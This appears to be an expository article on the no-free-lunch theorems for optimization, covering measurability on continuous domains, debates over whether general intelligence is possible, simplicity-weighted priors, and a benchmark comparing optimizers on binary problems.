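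Random search, the usual baseline for optimizers, gives another reason to want measurability. The chance that one uniformly random query finds a value below some level is the length of the set where the function is below that level. For a non-measurable function, that length may not exist. Rowe and colleagues had to add measurability conditions for the same reason when they extended their results to randomized optimizers, because otherwise the integrals might not be defined.

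The probability law that NFL is supposed to equalize can be undefined even for a deterministic optimizer. Suppose the function is white noise with normally distributed values, and an optimizer uses the exact value at its first point to choose its second, with a different second point for every possible first value. Whether the second value is negative then depends on the function at uncountably many points, but Kolmogorov's construction assigns probabilities only to events that depend on countably many.

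One way around this is to draw each value only when the optimizer queries it. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, credits Joseph Culberson with this view of the original theorem. White noise then causes no difficulty, because the values at unqueried points never need to exist. This approach also fits the information available to a black-box optimizer, since finitely many evaluations cannot show whether the values came from a measurable function.

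The better objection to assuming measurability is that the assumption affects search. A random function on a finite grid can take independent values at every point, but on an interval, measurability forces nearby values to be similar on average. An optimizer needs some regularity of this kind to beat random search. Anyone who reads NFL as a claim about complete ignorance can therefore fairly object that Auger and Teytaud assumed some knowledge of the function.

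They did not assume away much of it, though. Measurability is a reasonable condition for modelling real problems, but it does not limit how close two points must be before their values resemble each other. If the 0.1 in the correlation formula of the earlier Gaussian process is replaced with 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the process is still measurable, so it still offers a free lunch. On a grid of a trillion evenly spaced points, however, its values are practically independent, and no optimizer confined to that grid would gain anything detectable over random search. McDermott declined to take a side in the dispute, partly because real optimizers run in an effectively discrete setting.

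## No-free-lunch arguments against general-purpose optimization, 1997 to 2026

Some writers have used the NFL theorems to argue that no general-purpose optimizer can exist, and that general intelligence is impossible for the same reason. The argument has four steps:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, every optimizer performs equally well.
2. An optimizer that beats random search on some problems must therefore lose to it on others.
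3. So no optimizer is general-purpose.
4. Intelligence is a way of solving problems, so no intelligence is general either.

On a finite domain, the first two steps are correct if "all possible problems" means every function with equal weight. The third step follows only if a general-purpose optimizer must beat random search on average over all those functions, most of which have no pattern. People who want a general-purpose optimizer would usually be satisfied with one that works on the problems they have.

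### From optimizers to intelligence

Wolpert and Macready came close to the third step themselves. In a 2001 comment with Mario Köppen, which McDermott quotes, they wrote that all attempts to claim universal applicability for an algorithm "must be fruitless". They took this as a reason to fit the optimizer to the problem and discouraged more nihilistic readings.

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued that AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we know this from the no-free-lunch theorem, because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that the theorem is trivial and no guide to the limits of AI. He paraphrased it as meaning that one can't beat brute-force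 search on random instances of an optimization problem. McDermott, who also thinks the theorem is usually irrelevant in practice, objects to this wording. The instances of a problem such as route planning are a tiny share of the functions on its search space, and the theorem doesn't rule out an optimizer that beats brute force on all of those instances.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the no-free-lunch argument to play down the risk from superintelligent AI in his essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch*. According to Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Hoel also thinks a mutation that makes an organism fitter in one environment makes it less fit in others. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorems, because the environments where the organism does worse could all be ones that don't exist.

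In December 2025 the same disagreement came up between Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* describes the exchange. LeCun argued that even humans aren't really generalists, as Sullivan (2025) reported in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* Hassabis answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that, because of NFL, any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the distribution it is learning, but argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

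Hassabis's standard is low, because on a finite domain even an optimizer that tries every point in a fixed order will eventually find the minimum of any function. In practice, it matters how many evaluations an optimizer needs, and over how wide a range of problems.

### What generality costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed this question in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main example is predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. Someone who thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely can learn nothing from the tosses, and after 1,000 heads in a row still gives heads a 50% chance. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of

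(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After 1,000 heads, this is 1,001/1,002. The rule works about as well for a coin biased towards tails, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person is more general still, and can spot the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the tosses are heads.

Laplace's rule does worse than 50-50 guessing on some sequences, but only by a little. A standard measure of a prediction's loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Over 1,000 tosses, 50-50 guessing loses 1,000 bits whatever the sequence. Laplace's rule loses about 1,004 bits averaged over all sequences, and about 10 bits if every toss is heads. 50-50 guessing has the lowest possible average loss over all sequences, but few people would choose it to reduce their average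 loss by 4 bits.

Yudkowsky concluded that the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible sequences, so performance in a world drawn that way doesn't matter. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives much the same answer to people who cite the no-free-lunch theorems to dismiss worries about general AI.

Chollet also argued that all known intelligent systems are specialized, as octopuses are in being octopuses and humans in being human. Yudkowsky replied that no octopus could walk on the Moon, but humans have, because enough of the regularities they rely on also hold there. NFL cannot settle this part of the dispute, which is about how broad a real system's abilities are.

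### What the continuous theorem adds

Scaruffi connects general AI with the dispute over NFL on arbitrary domains, and considers the implications unresolved. The connection is weaker than it looks, because Auger and Teytaud's theorem only removes the first step of the argument against general-purpose optimization, and only for measurable random functions that are not constant. It does not identify the better optimizer, measure its advantage, or provide one that outperforms the others under every distribution.

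Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 are enough to show this:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x

If the function is always f, the best first query is 0. If it is always g, the best first query is 1. There is a free lunch in both cases, but the best first query for one function returns the highest value of the other. If f has probability p and g has probability 1 − p, a first query at x returns on average

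px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x

The best query is therefore 0 when p is above 1/2 and 1 when p is below 1/2. When p is exactly 1/2, every first query returns 1/2 on average. The NFL property still fails, because a query at 0.5 always returns 0.5, while a query at 0 returns either 0 or 1. But this difference doesn't help someone who only cares about the average value after one evaluation.

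So no optimizer is best on every problem, whether the domain is finite or continuous. This may be all that some critics of general intelligence mean. In a later paper, LeCun and co-authors argued that defining artificial general intelligence as truly general conflicts with NFL. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* paraphrases NFL as the claim that no single algorithm performs optimally across all problems. The two sloping functions are enough to prove that claim, so it doesn't require a theorem about averages.

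They also show how little it rules out. An optimizer that knows the function is f or g can query 0 first. If the value is 0, it has found the minimum. If the value is 1, the function must be g, so it queries 1 next. It finds either minimum within two evaluations, while the lower value from two uniformly random queries averages 1/3. An optimizer that handles both functions needs at most one more evaluation than one that specializes in a single function.

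### The finite-computer objection

Computers use only finitely many points, so a defender of the original argument can say that the finite theorem applies and the continuous one is irrelevant. Yang also considers a finite search space a good approximation for many problems.

But the NFL property also requires a point's neighbours to be no more informative about its value than distant points are, and rounding a problem to a grid does not ensure this. Suppose we restrict f and g to the 11 points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The smallest set that contains f and is closed under permutation has 11! = 39,916,800 functions. If they are all equally likely, every optimizer needs 6 queries on average to find the minimum. If only f and g are possible, the optimizer above needs one or two queries on the same grid.

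McDermott's example from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip through a set of cities, is more realistic. With six cities and the costs he chose, the best tour costs 6 and the worst costs 32. Swapping two neighbouring cities in the best tour gives six other tours, which cost 8 each. Now exchange the costs of the best and worst tours and leave the rest alone. McDermott uses simultaneous equations to show that the result is no longer a travelling salesman problem, but counting is enough if travel costs can't be negative:

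1. The six links of the formerly best tour must now add up to 32.
2. Each of the six neighbouring tours keeps four of those links, and each link appears in four of the tours.
3. Together, the neighbouring tours must therefore cost at least 4 × 32 = 128.
4. But they cost 6 × 8 = 48, which is a contradiction.

Travelling salesman problems are not closed under permutation, so NFL does not prevent one optimizer from beating another on them. McDermott adds that NFL compares performance only on a single search space. An optimizer that is good at planning routes need not be bad at fitting formulas to data, because the two problems have different search spaces.

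Genetic algorithms and hill climbing are already specialized for the kinds of problems people care about, because researchers have spent decades keeping methods that worked and discarding the rest. McDermott therefore thinks that the common response to NFL, designing a specialized optimizer for each application, misunderstands what specialization means. A single optimizer could even beat random search on every real-world problem without contradicting NFL. McDermott doubts that such an optimizer exists, but for empirical reasons.

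McDermott gives an anthropic argument that real problems have the structure these methods need. Organisms can evolve only in a world with regularities they can exploit, so the existence of observers justifies assuming such regularities. This is a good reason to expect structure in the world as a whole, but a weaker reason to expect it in a particular problem. For example, finding the key to a well-designed cipher is a real problem, but cryptographers try to ensure that an attacker can't tell when a key is nearly correct.

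### Weighting functions by simplicity

One way to make the assumption of structure precise, without choosing an application, is to treat simple functions as more likely. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave each function on a finite domain a probability proportional to

2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs f, given the domain and the possible values. Roughly, this is the distribution one gets by writing a program with coin tosses.

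The universal distribution, which gives higher probability to functions that shorter programs can describe, gives a free lunch on any sufficiently large domain. A short program can describe a function that equals 1 at the first point and 0 everywhere else, however large the domain is. If the 1 is at an arbitrary point instead, the program usually has to specify the location, which takes about 20 bits in a domain of a million points. The two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities, so the NFL property fails. Everitt and colleagues also proved that optimizers differ in how many evaluations they need on average to find the maximum, which is a more useful result than a difference on an unspecified score.

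However, they also proved a limit on the size of the advantage. For every computable optimizer a, there is a positive constant c such that

expected evaluations to find the maximum ≥ c · |X|

where |X| is the number of points in the domain. The proof uses a program that runs the optimizer on every possible function and outputs one on which it finds the maximum last. This program stays about the same length as the domain grows, so the probability of the bad function never falls below some constant. Since the optimizer needs |X| evaluations on that function, its average must grow at least in proportion to |X|.

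A similar limit holds even for optimizers that no computer could run. Functions that equal 1 at only one point are hard to search but simple to describe, so together they keep at least a fixed share of the probability on every domain. If all positions of the 1 are equally likely, finding it takes (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average, by Igel and Toussaint's formula.

This means that no optimizer can beat random search by more than a constant factor as the domain grows, which Everitt and colleagues describe as a small free lunch. But that factor may be enormous. They note that for an optimizer with a 100-bit description, the constant c in their bound could be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. On a domain of 10³⁰ points, the bound would then be about 0.8 evaluations, which is no restriction. The theorems that establish the free lunch also don't give it a minimum size, so they don't guarantee a useful advantage.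 The bound also concerns finding the exact maximum, and a good value may be much easier to find.

### Wolpert's later defence

Wolpert has continued to defend the theorems. According to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, which summarizes one of his later papers, he values them as tools for analysing non-uniform distributions and for comparing algorithms without assuming any distribution. They also expose assumptions researchers make without noticing. He argues that their importance never lay in the uniform distribution.

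Wolpert's example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the best. He points out that it performs no better than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst, unless one assumes some relationship between the likely problems and the candidate algorithms, and that nobody has formalized this assumption.

The three-point domain from the first section gives a small example. One rule always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. We see f(1), choose a rule, and use it to predict f(2). Cross-validation chooses the rule that was right about f(1), and anti-cross-validation chooses the other. If all eight functions are equally likely, both methods are right half the time. Under the first section's other distribution, which draws the number of 1s first, cross-validation is right two-thirds of the time and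 anti-cross-validation one-third of the time.

Since no optimizer beats another under either distribution, the optimization theorem alone does not support conclusions about intelligence. A separate no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning covers prediction, but it also averages over all possible problems.

Wolpert and McDermott disagree about what someone must know to use an optimizer. Wolpert and Macready wrote in 1997 that the existence of structure in a problem doesn't justify choosing a particular algorithm, because the structure must be known and reflected in the choice. McDermott replies that an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. Both are right. An optimizer can exploit a regularity that nobody has identified, but the user then needs some other reason to expect it to work on the next problem, such as its record on similar ones.

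### A test on binary problems

García-Martínez, Rodriguez and Lozano (2012) compared five standard optimizers in *Arbitrary function optimisation with metaheuristics*. They drew 1,000 instances at random from ten classes of problems in the research literature, all with solutions that can be written as strings of 0s and 1s. One class consisted of deceptive problems. Each optimizer had a million evaluations per instance, and they ranked the optimizers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by the best value each found.

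| Optimizer | How it searches | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tabu search | Moves between neighbours without undoing recent changes | 2.05 |
| Simulated annealing | Accepts some worse solutions, and fewer as time goes on | 2.55 |
| Multiple local search | Improves one solution until stuck, then restarts | 2.76 |
| CHC | Evolves a population of 50 solutions | 2.87 |
| Random search | Samples solutions at random | 4.77 |

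The ranks barely changed in 50 repetitions with different random instances. Tabu search led only after about 100,000 evaluations. At the start, random sampling was better than exploring the neighbourhood of one solution. The best method therefore depended on the number of evaluations allowed as well as the problem, though random search was clearly the worst by the end.

García-Martínez and colleagues then shuffled the solutions of smaller problems, with 20 to 32 binary variables, so that neighbouring solutions no longer had related values. The differences disappeared among versions of the optimizers that never revisited a solution, as NFL predicts. The differences returned on the unshuffled small problems, and random search was not among the best in any of the ten classes. This is good evidence that the optimizers were exploiting relationships between neighbouring solutions.

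The paper also estimates the probability that NFL holds for real-world binary problems as 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is much too confident. The reasoning is that ten undiscovered classes would have to favour random search strongly enough to cancel out the ten tested. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next class a 1/12 chance of being like that, and García-Martínez and colleagues raised this to the tenth power. But under Laplace's rule, each such class makes the next one more likely. The correct product is

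1/12 × 2/13 × 3/14 × … × 10/21 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁶

which is almost 180,000 times larger. Even this treats the ten classes as a fair sample of real-world problems, although researchers are more likely to publish problems on which their methods make some progress.
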